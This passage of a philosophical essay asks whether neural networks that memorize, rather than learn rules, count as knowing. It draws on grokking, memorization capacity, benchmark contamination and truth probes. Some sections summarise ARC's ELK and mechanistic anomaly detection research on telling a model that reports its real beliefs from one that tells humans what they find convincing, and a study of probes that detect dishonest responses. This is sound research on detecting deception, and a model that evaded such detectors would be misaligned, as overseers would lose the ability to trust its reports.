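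Even then, "compact" is ambiguous, because whether a tablebase counts as compact depends on how long a program may take to produce it. Given enough time, a short program can generate an entire chess tablebase from the rules, so the tablebase has a short description. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) discusses a similar point about AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games without a set of training examples. The rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed would be enough to specify the finished network, but producing it from them would take a great deal of computation. The post suggests describing such a network by a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. For a tablebase, the series could start with the short generating program and end with the files themselves.

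### The right history of learning

Dretske's contrast between learned and inherited wiring suggests requiring that R guide S's actions because R corresponded to the fact when S was learning. This would exclude a table whose entries came together by chance, but not a table driver that photographed each new sign, tried a road and stored the turn that led to the depot.

The main drawback is that two internally identical systems could differ in what they know. It would be odd to deny that a Swampman-like accidental duplicate of the sign reader can learn from today's sign where the depot is.

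ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) rejects a similar demand for explanations. It says that a network's weights "screen off the training process", so the weights should be enough to explain any behaviour, without mentioning how the network acquired them. But ARC's recent plans depend on watching networks train. As *A Mike's-Eye View* explains, most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's workings were hidden this way, inspecting the finished weights would not reveal them. ARC therefore wants to record each structure as training creates it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which studies simple networks with random weights, also says that applying such methods to trained networks will probably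 require access to the training process.

ARC's two positions are compatible, because an explanation may not need to mention the network's history even if nobody could find the explanation without using that history. Likewise, a history of learning can be good evidence that a system knows something without being part of what its knowledge consists in.

### Reasons and "just because"

ARC's interest in explanations began with a proposal in the ELK report to examine a model's "reasons". People expect a diamond that nobody touches to stay where it is. Two kinds of model will give answers that fit this expectation. One reports what the predictor believes, and its answers fit because the predictor's workings contain the same regularity. The other reports what a human would conclude from the video, and its answers fit because it searches for a story that people would find consistent. Christiano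 and colleagues hoped to train models to be consistent for the first reason.

Christiano and colleagues thought of a reason as a way of verifying that a model is probably consistent. The simplest reason, "just because", is to run the whole computation on many inputs and see that it works. A better one might point to a strong connection between two neurons, one representing that the diamond is in the room after ten minutes and the other that it is there after eleven. They were more excited about this approach than any other, but admitted that they couldn't say what reasons are.

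An observer at the depot gate can't explain why the driver succeeds. If the driver relies on a single lookup table, looking inside adds only a little. It shows that each entry is right, but nothing in the driver connects one right entry with another.

*Finding gliders in the game of life* (Christiano 2022) shows how a reason could separate a normal success from a coincidence. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. In the paper's example, two sensors lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, the first would fire and the second would fire exactly 100 steps later on about 0.0001% of steps. This actually happens on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often, because gliders pass from one sensor to the other.

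That explanation assumes that a glider appeared and that nothing got in its way. One can check both assumptions for each new pair of firings. If two separate gliders hit the sensors 100 steps apart, the readings look the same, but the usual explanation doesn't apply. However, the test might also flag the firings as abnormal when a glider did travel between the sensors but had an unusual origin, such as a rare structure that produces gliders.

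ARC hoped to treat the diamond in the same way. If a robber replaced it with an atom-for-atom copy, the picture would stay the same, but no longer for the normal reason. In the experiments with the word "Bob", one detector scored 0.95 at separating truthful from untruthful behaviour, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many detectors and found none that worked across all models and tasks. By 2026 ARC had mostly deprioritised this line of work. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody had managed to state the hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

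### Whether there is always a reason

A search for reasons can succeed only if reasons exist. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. To make this precise, ARC considers circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. Suppose that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, so if the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, the probability of this would be about

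(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

which is already around 1 in 10¹⁴ when n is 5. Some circuits do have the property, for obvious reasons. One that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones.

ARC conjectures that every circuit with this property has a structure that a fairly short hint could point out. More exactly, it conjectures that some efficient checking program accepts at least one hint for every such circuit, but accepts no hint for 99% of random circuits.

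Small coincidences don't need an explanation. Jacob Hilton of ARC gives the example of a possibility that takes 10 bits to specify and should occur 1% of the time. Since 10 bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, about ten should occur by chance. Likewise, one perfect record among 1,024 guessers is unsurprising.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) applies the distinction to estimating a network's average output. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that the average is 0, but the output is 1 on each of the first hundred inputs tried. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. The kind of method ARC wants would count those hundred results but keep its estimate for all other inputs at 0 until it had a structural explanation of the pattern. This counterintuitive rule separates finding a reason for repeated success from inferring that there must be one. ARC conjectures that such methods,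 given the right explanation, can always match sampling for the same amount of computation.

Some facts may still have to be checked case by case. If a circuit ignores all but ten of its inputs and happens to output 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations, ARC would explain why only ten inputs matter but treat the 49% as unexplainable randomness.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano says ARC is betting that everything a computation does has a good explanation, and that finding such explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training the networks. Christiano thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than even odds. Christiano's example is GPT-5.6, which solves a high proportion of randomly generated maths problems. Nobody can yet work out that proportion by analysing the network, so the only way to learn it is to run the model and count the right answers.

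## How memorizing is told apart from learning a rule

The example at the fork specifies how each driver works, but researchers have to find out how a trained neural network works. Training may produce a rule that also works on new examples, or something more like the table driver's photographs. A memorizing network gets its training examples right by storing them, without a rule that works on new ones. Researchers measure memorization in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same network.

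### Four measurements

The simplest measurement compares accuracy on the training examples with accuracy on examples that researchers held out of training:

gap = training accuracy − held-out accuracy.

Suppose the table driver has photographs of 1,000 signs and guesses when nothing matches. It gets all 1,000 right but only about half of a new batch, so its gap is about 50 percentage points. The sign reader's gap is zero. But the gap means little for facts that follow no rule. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so every system will fail on held-out ones. The gap can also be misleadingly small if the held-out examples closely resemble the training examples.

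Another approach is to train the network with and without a single example x:

effect of x = P(right on x, trained with x) − P(right on x, trained without x).

Without photograph 17, the table driver has to guess at today's sign, an effect of 0.5, while the sign reader is unaffected. But if the table driver has two photographs of the same sign, removing one changes nothing, even though the driver is still only looking things up. This matters for language models because *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes evidence that they piece together memories from partly overlapping passages. The method also requires repeated training, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

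Researchers often test language models for memorization by checking whether they can reproduce text verbatim. Under a definition from 2019, a model has memorized a string if it produces the second half when given the first. Later definitions allow other prompts, sometimes with a limit on their length. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object that a model can produce a string without having memorized it, for example by writing "cat" a thousand times on request or completing a sum it has never encountered. The test can also miss memorization. In some of their experiments, they could tell quite reliably which passages a model had trained on (a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing), even though the model could not reproduce any of them.

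Morris and colleagues prefer to count bits. Let p(x) be the probability that the trained model gives to a text x, and p_ref(x) the probability given by a reference model that represents general patterns in the data. The trained model has memorized about

log₂ max(p(x), p_ref(x)) − log₂ p_ref(x)

bits of x. A correct sum adds almost nothing, because a good reference model predicts it too. Dividing the total by the number of parameters, which are mostly weights, gives bits per parameter. The result depends on the choice of reference model, and it measures how much the model has stored, not what the model can do with it.

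### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one. They then trained standard image networks on the relabeled photographs without changing the settings. The table gives the accuracy of networks trained without the usual measures against overfitting.

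| Network | Labels | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | True | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| Small Inception | Random | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | True | 100.0 | 76.07 |
| AlexNet | Random | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three-layer perceptron | True | 100.0 | 52.39 |
| Three-layer perceptron | Random | 100.0 | 10.48 |

Guessing would score 10% on the test. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones. The networks also learned labels for images of pure noise.

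Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples, where each example consists of d numbers. For the table driver's 1,000 photographs, at 32 × 32 pixels each,

2 × 1,000 + 1,024 = 3,024

weights are enough, whichever turns the list pairs with the photographs.

These results undermined the idea that networks do well on new examples because they cannot fit arbitrary data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle, since networks generalize well even though the class of functions they can learn isn't simple. A network's ability to memorize is therefore poor evidence that it has memorized. The same Inception network fitted both sets of labels perfectly, and only its accuracy on new photographs showed which set contained a pattern.

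Even the networks trained on random labels had learned more than a list of images and their labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on random labels and then trained them further on fresh images. The earlier training sometimes helped with the new task and sometimes hurt, so the networks had learned something about the images themselves, which can't be seen from a test accuracy of 10%.

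### Grokking

A network can also memorize first and learn a rule much later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to do arithmetic modulo 97. Numbers in this arithmetic wrap round as on a clock, so 96 + 2 = 1. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

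For division, the full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and it needed nearly a million to get almost all of them right. Power and colleagues called this late improvement "grokking". The delay isn't essential to learning a rule, since Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) eliminated it for arithmetic in *Omnigrok*. They also produced it with images, language and molecules.

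In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the rule that one such network had learned for adding numbers modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 10,000 passes through them, it was almost always right on the remaining pairs.

The network turns each number n into an angle, 2πkn/113, for each of five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and wrapping round at 113 takes care of itself, because it corresponds to whole turns of the circle. The network scores each possible answer c to a + b by a weighted version of

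Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

At the right answer, all five cosines equal 1, so with equal weights they add up to 5. For an answer that is one too high, the total is about −2. With only one value of k, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Using several values widens that gap.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's output, which reduced its performance to chance. Removing everything else slightly improved it. They could then look for the same mechanism in earlier versions of the network:

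- **Up to 1,400 passes:** the network stored the training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies.
- **From 1,400 to 9,400:** the mechanism formed, and performance on the training pairs came to depend on it. Performance on held-out pairs stayed poor.
- **From 9,400 to 14,000:** the network lost its stored answers, and performance on held-out pairs suddenly improved.

Someone who measured only the gap during the middle period would have thought the network was purely memorizing, although it had already learned much of the rule. Nanda and colleagues attribute the loss of the stored answers to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, because the rule needs smaller weights than the stored answers do. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their most dramatic example, so it cannot be the only cause of grokking.

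Since a lookup table could give the same 12,769 answers, the evidence that this network computes them comes from inside it.

### Biographies that a model could not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied facts that a model can only memorize. Their training data included 100,000 invented biographies with details such as date of birth, city of birth and university subject (*Paper Summary #14*, 2026). According to MBZUAI's *Physics of Language Models* (2023), the abstract of a talk on this work, a model that reached zero training loss on the biographies sometimes could not learn, even with further training, to answer a question as simple as when someone was born.

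*Physics of Language Models* reports that models retrieved facts reliably only if the training data presented them in different ways, for example by paraphrasing a biography or shuffling its sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li used simple probes to find out why. Models that answered successfully tended to store the facts in their internal representation of the person's name. Otherwise, the facts were spread over the representations of other words in the biography, which made them hard to retrieve from the name alone, much as a person may be able to recall the fourth line of a poem only by reciting the first three.

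A test of verbatim reproduction and a count of bits would both count these biographies as memorized. Neither would reveal that a model could complete a biography but not answer a question about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) later distinguished retrieving a fact from classifying it (is the birth year even?), comparing it with another fact, and searching in reverse for the person it belongs to. They found models excellent at retrieval but questioned whether they could use facts flexibly.

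### How much a network can store

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which offer no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained

64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits.

They trained small models built like GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on more and more of these sequences. Each model stored everything at first, then reached a limit that more data did not raise. The limit averaged 3.51 bits per parameter, or 3.83 when the researchers stored each parameter with twice as many bits. The largest model in this comparison had 6.86 million parameters and held about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 complete sequences.

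Other experiments give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this estimate with Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of about 2 bits per parameter, which comes from invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels and got only 0.78 bits per parameter. Both random-data experiments found that capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the ratio evidently depends on the data and the training.

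These figures are also lower bounds, because longer or better training might store more. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives an example of what the method can miss. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train on top of an existing model. On the largest dataset, training an adapter for one model reduced the number of bits needed to encode an unseen random sequence from 1,068 to about 840. That is still more than the 704 bits needed without a model, and no training sequence fell below 704 either, so the measured memorization was zero. The adapter had learned the general statistics of random tokens, and the method does not count sequences that an adapter has only partly learned.

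With ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that models stored individual passages until they reached capacity, and only then began to improve on new text. One explanation is that a network without room for each example has to reuse what the examples have in common. But lack of room can't be the only reason that networks learn rules. The answers to Nanda and colleagues' training pairs amount to about 26,000 bits, and their network had more than 200,000 weights. Even at 0.78 bits per parameter, it could have stored the answers several times over.

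### Test problems that a model had already seen

Held-out accuracy is informative only if the test problems are new to the model, which is hard to guarantee when it has trained on much of the internet. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the beginning of a published maths problem and checked whether they could complete it. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the question with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and gave the correct answer, 7.

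The table shows the percentage of problems that two models completed word for word when given the first 60% of each one. MATH-500 is a widely used set of problems, AIME is an American competition, and the LiveMathBench problems date from May 2025.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 0.0 |

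Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. This contrast is hard to explain unless Qwen had trained on the older problems. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that leading commercial models accurately filled in missing answer options from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, far more often than expected by chance.

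A few exact completions are weak evidence of memorization on their own. When Wu and colleagues supplied 80% of each problem, Qwen completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems exactly and Llama three. Both models predate that competition, so the endings were probably predictable from the text supplied.

A model that has seen a problem may also be able to solve it, so Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems of any length they chose. Qwen's accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps increased, as one would expect if it was calculating and sometimes making mistakes. Surprisingly, training Qwen with random rewards had improved its score on MATH-500. On the new problems, random rewards did not reliably improve its accuracy, but correct rewards did. They conclude that the random rewards had mainly helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorized.

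### Altered problems

A tester can change a familiar problem so that the stored answer is wrong. If the question about 2²⁴ used 2³⁶, the correct answer would change from 7 to 8. A model that still answered 7 would probably be reciting. One correct answer to the altered version would be weaker evidence that the model had learned a rule, since it might have seen that version too.

Chess allows a larger version of this test, because the rules stay the same however strange the position. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave models three sets of 500 positions. The first set contained familiar positions, each of which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The researchers produced the second set by playing ten random moves for each side, and the third by scattering pieces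 over the board. The table gives the percentage of illegal moves for two models at their lowest reasoning settings.

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| After random moves | 8.2 | 17.0 |
| Scattered pieces | 51.6 | 72.0 |

Unfamiliar positions may be harder to play well, but a player who has fully learned how the pieces move should not start making illegal moves. Pleiss and colleagues regard the models' illegal moves as their best evidence that the models had not learned a general representation of chess. But nearly half of Claude's illegal moves were answers in invalid notation, although the pattern remained when the researchers used the moves the models had also given in another notation. The researchers described the board to the models in only one text format, so some errors may come from misreading the position. They also did not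 compare the models with human players.

In positions made by scattering pieces on the board, GPT-5 lost the equivalent of about 8.5 pawns per move with minimal reasoning and about 3 with moderate reasoning, counting each illegal move as a loss of 10. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memory, because it cut the loss by 77% in familiar positions and only 65% in scattered ones. But a model can hardly have memorized the best move in a newly scattered position, so the 65% improvement seems to require some computation. The newest model in the study dates from February 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

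### Orbits without gravity

A network that does very well on new examples may still have learned a different rule from the one that generated them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems it had not seen.

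Under Isaac Newton's law of gravity, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on a sample of correct forces, then had it predict the rest. They used a program to search for a formula that fitted the predictions. For five random samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one mass. The same search recovered the correct law when the predictions came from a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities.

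This test shows how a network extends a few new examples, which its original predictions cannot show. A network whose predictions were organized around masses and distances should learn forces easily. Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the test to three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They supplied ten force values for each of five solar systems without saying what the numbers represented, and most of the results were poor.

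*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to the network's design. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so at the start of training nothing in its input showed that neighbouring positions were close together. Liu and colleagues supplied ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training. A network that could use the last 100 positions then learned the dimensions of each planet's ellipse, as Kepler had described them. A network restricted to the last two positions represented the force with a correlation measure (R²) of 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for the 100-position network.

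Liu and colleagues conclude that simple design choices decide whether a transformer learns Kepler's description or Newton's. Their task was easier than Vafa and colleagues' because all their suns had the same mass. They read the force from the network's activations but did not test whether the network would use it in new tasks. They describe the network that fits ellipses as effectively memorizing, which seems too harsh. Fitting an ellipse to a new orbit is following a rule, even if the rule is less general than Newton's, and this network predicted long stretches of an orbit more accurately than the Newtonian one did.

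### From storing to computing

These experiments suggest a range, with an exact lookup table at one end and the network that adds by rotating angles near the other. Power and colleagues' networks never learned a general rule for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even with 95% of the table to train on, and effectively memorized their examples. But with a similar amount of training, a network learned an operation that used division when y was odd and subtraction when y was even, so what it learned had to cover two cases.

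Some networks combine many partial rules, which puts them between memorizing answers and learning a general rule. Suppose one partial rule gives the last digit of 58 + 68 as 6, and another places the sum between 120 and 129. Neither is enough to find the sum alone, but together they give 126. Vafa and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, one of arithmetic and one of the board game Othello, that found networks using such "bags of heuristics". A network like this can get many sums right that it has never encountered, and still fail where its rules conflict or don't cover the case.

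Vafa and colleagues' own Othello experiments support the same conclusion. Their transformer's top-ranked next move was legal 99.9% of the time. They then trained it on small sets of arbitrary labels, giving the same label to any two games that had led to the same board. If it had organized games by board, it should have extended each label to other games with that board, but it did so no better than a transformer with no Othello training. Its mistakes suggested that it tended to group boards by their legal moves, which is enough to choose a legal move but not to record every piece.

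Yet the network had learned much about the board from Othello training. When the researchers trained it to report which colour had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the transformer without Othello training. It is therefore more accurate to say that the network had partly learned the game than that it had memorized or fully learned it.

A network can also learn a rule for some examples and memorize others. Zhang and colleagues randomized varying proportions of the CIFAR10 labels. Their networks fitted every training label each time, and test accuracy fell gradually as the proportion of random labels increased. The networks had learned the pattern in the remaining labels and memorized the random ones. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that many realistic tasks require both rules and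 memorization. In language, for example, regular verbs follow a rule and irregular verbs must be memorized.

A network can also memorize more without learning less of a rule. *Memory Dial* (2026) trained GPT-2 Small with an adjustable pressure to memorize. From the lowest setting to the highest, accuracy on questions the model had seen rose by about 9 percentage points on one test and 20 on another, while accuracy on unseen questions changed by no more than 0.3 points. A single position on the range between memorizing and using a rule can therefore describe how a network handles a particular kind of problem, but not the network as a whole.

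## Whether a memorizing network would count as knowing

Addition modulo 113 is a good case for testing the repairs because every question has exactly one right answer and we can list all the questions. Numbers wrap round at 113, so 58 + 68 = 13, and there are 113² = 12,769 ordered pairs to add. Suppose a network has trained on 30% of them, about 3,830, and has only memorized the answers. It gets all of those pairs right, but on the rest it does no better than chance, 1/113 or about 0.9%.

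Nanda and colleagues found that a real network that still fails on new pairs may already contain part of the rule. The pure memorizer is therefore an idealization, and we have to judge whether it knows by applying the definitions of knowledge, not by running an experiment.

### One sum at a time

If knowledge requires only success at a goal, then a memorizing network that has the goal of answering correctly knows the sum 58 + 68 modulo 113, because it outputs the right answer, 13.

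Safety and sensitivity add no further requirement if they are applied only to that sum. The sum is a necessary truth, like the product on Mathema's broken calculator, so the answer is trivially safe and sensitivity cannot be tested.

But if someone had mistyped the answer in the training data as 31, the memorizer would have stored 31, just as image networks stored random labels. A network that computed every answer by the rule would still have output 13. The memorizer's answer is therefore only as safe as its labels. If a reliable program generated the labels, the answer is very safe, and at least as safe as much of what people know on good authority.

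### Neighbouring sums

The usual repair for necessary truths is to count errors about similar questions. The nearest neighbours of 58 + 68 are 57 + 68, 59 + 68, 58 + 67 and 58 + 69. If the training pairs are a random 30%, the probability that the network has stored all four is

0.3⁴ = 0.81%,

so only about 31 of its 3,830 stored pairs have a full set of stored neighbours. On this version of safety, the network knows roughly 31 sums.

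That is a strange result. Whether the network knows what 58 + 68 is would depend on whether someone happened to include 57 + 68 in the training set, although that pair plays no part in the answer. It makes more sense to treat failure on the neighbours as evidence about the mechanism. The reversed sum is more troubling. A network that stores ordered pairs one by one has a 70% chance of never having stored 68 + 58, and would then be guessing. A person who could say what 58 + 68 was but had no idea about 68 + 58 would seem to have learned a string of sounds. (A real network might learn to ignore the order, but then it would no longer be a pure memorizer.)

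The failure disappears if the network's method is described as "answer stored pairs", which never goes wrong. This is the generality problem again, but here the network's behavior on unfamiliar pairs can help us choose a description. If a network abstains on pairs it hasn't stored, or at least spreads its probability evenly over the 113 possible answers, the narrow description is fair because the network treats those pairs differently. A network that answers every pair with equal confidence has one method, which is wrong about 69% of the time.

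A tester can check this from the network's loss, which here is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gives to the right answer. An even spread gives a loss of

ln 113 ≈ 4.73.

If the loss on unseen pairs is well above 4.73, the network typically gives the right answer less probability than an even spread would, so it is confidently wrong.

### New pairs and inner states

Success across counterfactual environments again depends on which environments the tester chooses. The network is right 0.3 + 0.7/113 = 30.6% of the time on pairs drawn from the whole table, 0.9% of the time on new pairs, and every time on training pairs.

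The memorizer more easily meets the requirement that an inner state explain the success. No state can correlate with a fact that never varies, so the condition has to concern which answer is right across different pairs. Among stored pairs, the network's internal response correlates with the right answer and causes the output. If an engineer replaced the activations for 58 + 68 with those for 20 + 30, another stored pair, the network would output 50. The condition holds pair by pair, as it did for the table driver and its photographs.

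Nothing in the memorizing network connects one pair with another, however, but a single mechanism accounts for nearly all the behavior of the network that learned the rule. When Nanda and colleagues replaced that network's output scores with a weighted sum of cosines at the five frequencies, its loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses a distinction that fits this contrast. A system *conforms* to a rule if its behaviour matches the rule, whatever goes on inside. It has *explicit* knowledge of the rule if it retrieves a stored statement of it. Between the two is *tacit* knowledge, a notion Budding takes from the philosopher Martin Davies (1990). Here the system has no statement of the rule, but the rule describes an inner structure that guides its behaviour. Among other things, Davies requires causal systematicity, which means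 roughly that the same structure must be at work in all the cases the rule covers. A table of all 12,769 sums would conform to addition without tacit knowledge of it. The memorizer has only 30% of the table, so it doesn't conform to addition.

| Condition | Memorizer, on a stored pair | Network with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bare success | Met | Met |
| Safety for this sum alone | Trivially met | Trivially met |
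| Sensitivity | Nothing to test | Nothing to test |
| Safety across neighbouring sums | Fails for about 99% of stored pairs, unless the method is "answer stored pairs" | Met |
| Success on new pairs | Fails | Met |
| An inner state explains the success | Met, pair by pair | Met |
| One structure explains all the successes | Fails | Met |

The natural reading of these results is that the memorizer knows roughly 3,830 sums but doesn't know how to add. Levesque reaches the same verdict about the reader who memorized every answer.

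There is a serious objection to saying that the memorizing network knows even the sums. It receives 58 and 68 as arbitrary symbols. If someone had shuffled all the answers before training, it would have learned the shuffled table just as well, so nothing in it seems to make its answers about addition. The network with the rule relies on the order of the numbers, and a shuffled table would have had no rule for it to learn. One can reply that the memorizer's symbols stand for numbers because the people who wrote the table used them that way, much as a schoolchild can repeat a fact about quarks while barely understanding what a quark is. But the child can at least use the word in other ways. It would be easier to credit the memorizer with knowing the sum if it could also use 58 + 68 = 13 to work out 13 − 68.

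### Facts that follow no rule

Failure on new pairs of numbers counts against the memorizer because addition follows a rule. People have to memorize capitals too, since no rule generates them, so storing "Canberra" is no reason to deny that a network knows the capital of Australia.

Researchers have often treated correct answers as enough for knowledge. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues counted a language model as knowing a fact if it could correctly complete a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". *Are language models rational?* (2024) similarly argues that people naturally take many models to know what the capital of France is because they answer correctly, and that since knowing something involves believing it, models have beliefs. But the paper also doubts that a dictionary knows anything, even though people can learn from one. A program that printed a dictionary entry on request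 would answer questions too, so correct answers alone can't distinguish the model from the dictionary.

Three other tests suit arbitrary facts better. A tester can reword the question, for example by asking where Australia's parliament sits. The tester can also check whether the system uses the fact in inference, perhaps by asking whether a traveller to the capital should book a flight to Sydney. Finally, the tester can change the fact, or tell the system that it has changed, and see which answers change with it.

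Budding discusses an experiment from 2022 that combines the last two. Meng and colleagues found where a language model stored the association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris, and changed it to Berlin. The model then responded to other prompts as if the tower were in Berlin, for example by mentioning the Brandenburg Gate on the walk there. Editing an entry that served only one question could not have had this effect. Budding calls the evidence for tacit knowledge in language models convincing but preliminary, which seems right. The Brandenburg Gate answer needs little more than a link from Berlin to its best-known landmark, though the same may be true of much human inference about places.

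### Whether internal truth signals survive rewording

Other researchers have tested the effect of rewording by looking inside models. They train probes to separate true statements from false ones, then reword the statements. A probe score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models by adding typos and stray punctuation to statements, putting them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translating them into French and Spanish. On simple factual statements with the original wording, probes on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored at least 0.96. Scores fell as the text became less like what the model had probably trained on. Negating the statements did not lower the most flexible probe's scores, so the signal was not just a response to familiar sentences.

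They trained a fresh probe on each altered set of statements, so the drop can't be due merely to the old probe failing to transfer. They also repeated the test using only exam questions the model had answered correctly. The signal was stronger on those questions, but it declined about as steeply. A correct answer to the standard wording therefore did not show that the signal behind it was robust.

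It is less clear how much this shows about knowledge. People also do worse on garbled sentences because they are hard to read, and someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia may be unable to confirm it in Finnish. The translations are the most difficult result for anyone who wants to credit the model with knowledge, since they sharply weakened the signal even though the model did not assign the translated text a lower probability. Haller and colleagues accept that some of their changes are unnatural, and say that good paraphrases are hard to produce automatically.

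*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) does use paraphrases. It studies models trained further on wrong answers, in which a direction in the activations separated honest from dishonest responses with a score of at least 0.9997. On 106 held-out questions, replacing words with synonyms lowered the score to between 0.53 and 0.59. Rearranging the sentences, or translating them into another language and back, had a similar effect. But the direction came only from the original questions, so the models may have represented honesty on the paraphrased questions in some other way that it missed.

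The labels are another weak point, because they record what people consider true, and the model may never have been trained on the fact. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example of the false statement that the city of Bissau is in Congo. If a model has learned nothing about Bissau, the probe has nothing to detect. They added statements about invented places, medicines and words, and found that standard probes often confidently classified these as true or false. Their own probe has a third category, "neither", and transferred better between topics.

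They also tested whether these signals affect what a model writes. They gave the model an unfinished sentence such as "The city of Riga is in", pushed the activations in the direction that a probe associated with truth, and compared the change in the probability of the right next word with the change for a random one. The standardized effect was 0.44 for their probe and 0.41 for an older one that had transferred poorly between topics. A signal can therefore influence the output, as the causal condition requires, without being a general signal of truth.

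Irrelevant information can also make models abandon correct answers. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models whether true statements, such as that Surat is in India, were correct. They then asked again after showing the models 100 statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk in a country called Jamoates. The models often withdrew more than half of their correct answers. They generally withdrew fewer after seeing statements from familiar fiction, such as one about SpongeBob's home town of Bikini Bottom.

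A person who knew where Surat was wouldn't give up that belief on hearing about Norminsk. But Dies and colleagues counted "neither true nor false" as withdrawing the answer, and a model might choose that option because it treated the whole conversation as being about an imaginary world. All four studies used open models, mostly with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so they may be weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Haller and colleagues got conflicting results on model size. Their largest Llama model had the least robust signal by one probe, but size helped slightly when they asked the models directly.

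### Facts that go out of date

Unlike a sum, the name of a capital can change. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in March 2019 and restored the old name in September 2022. Suppose a network trained on data ending in 2018 has answered "Astana" ever since. If success alone is enough for knowledge, the network knew the capital's name in 2018, didn't know it in 2020, and knows it again now, though nothing in the network has changed.

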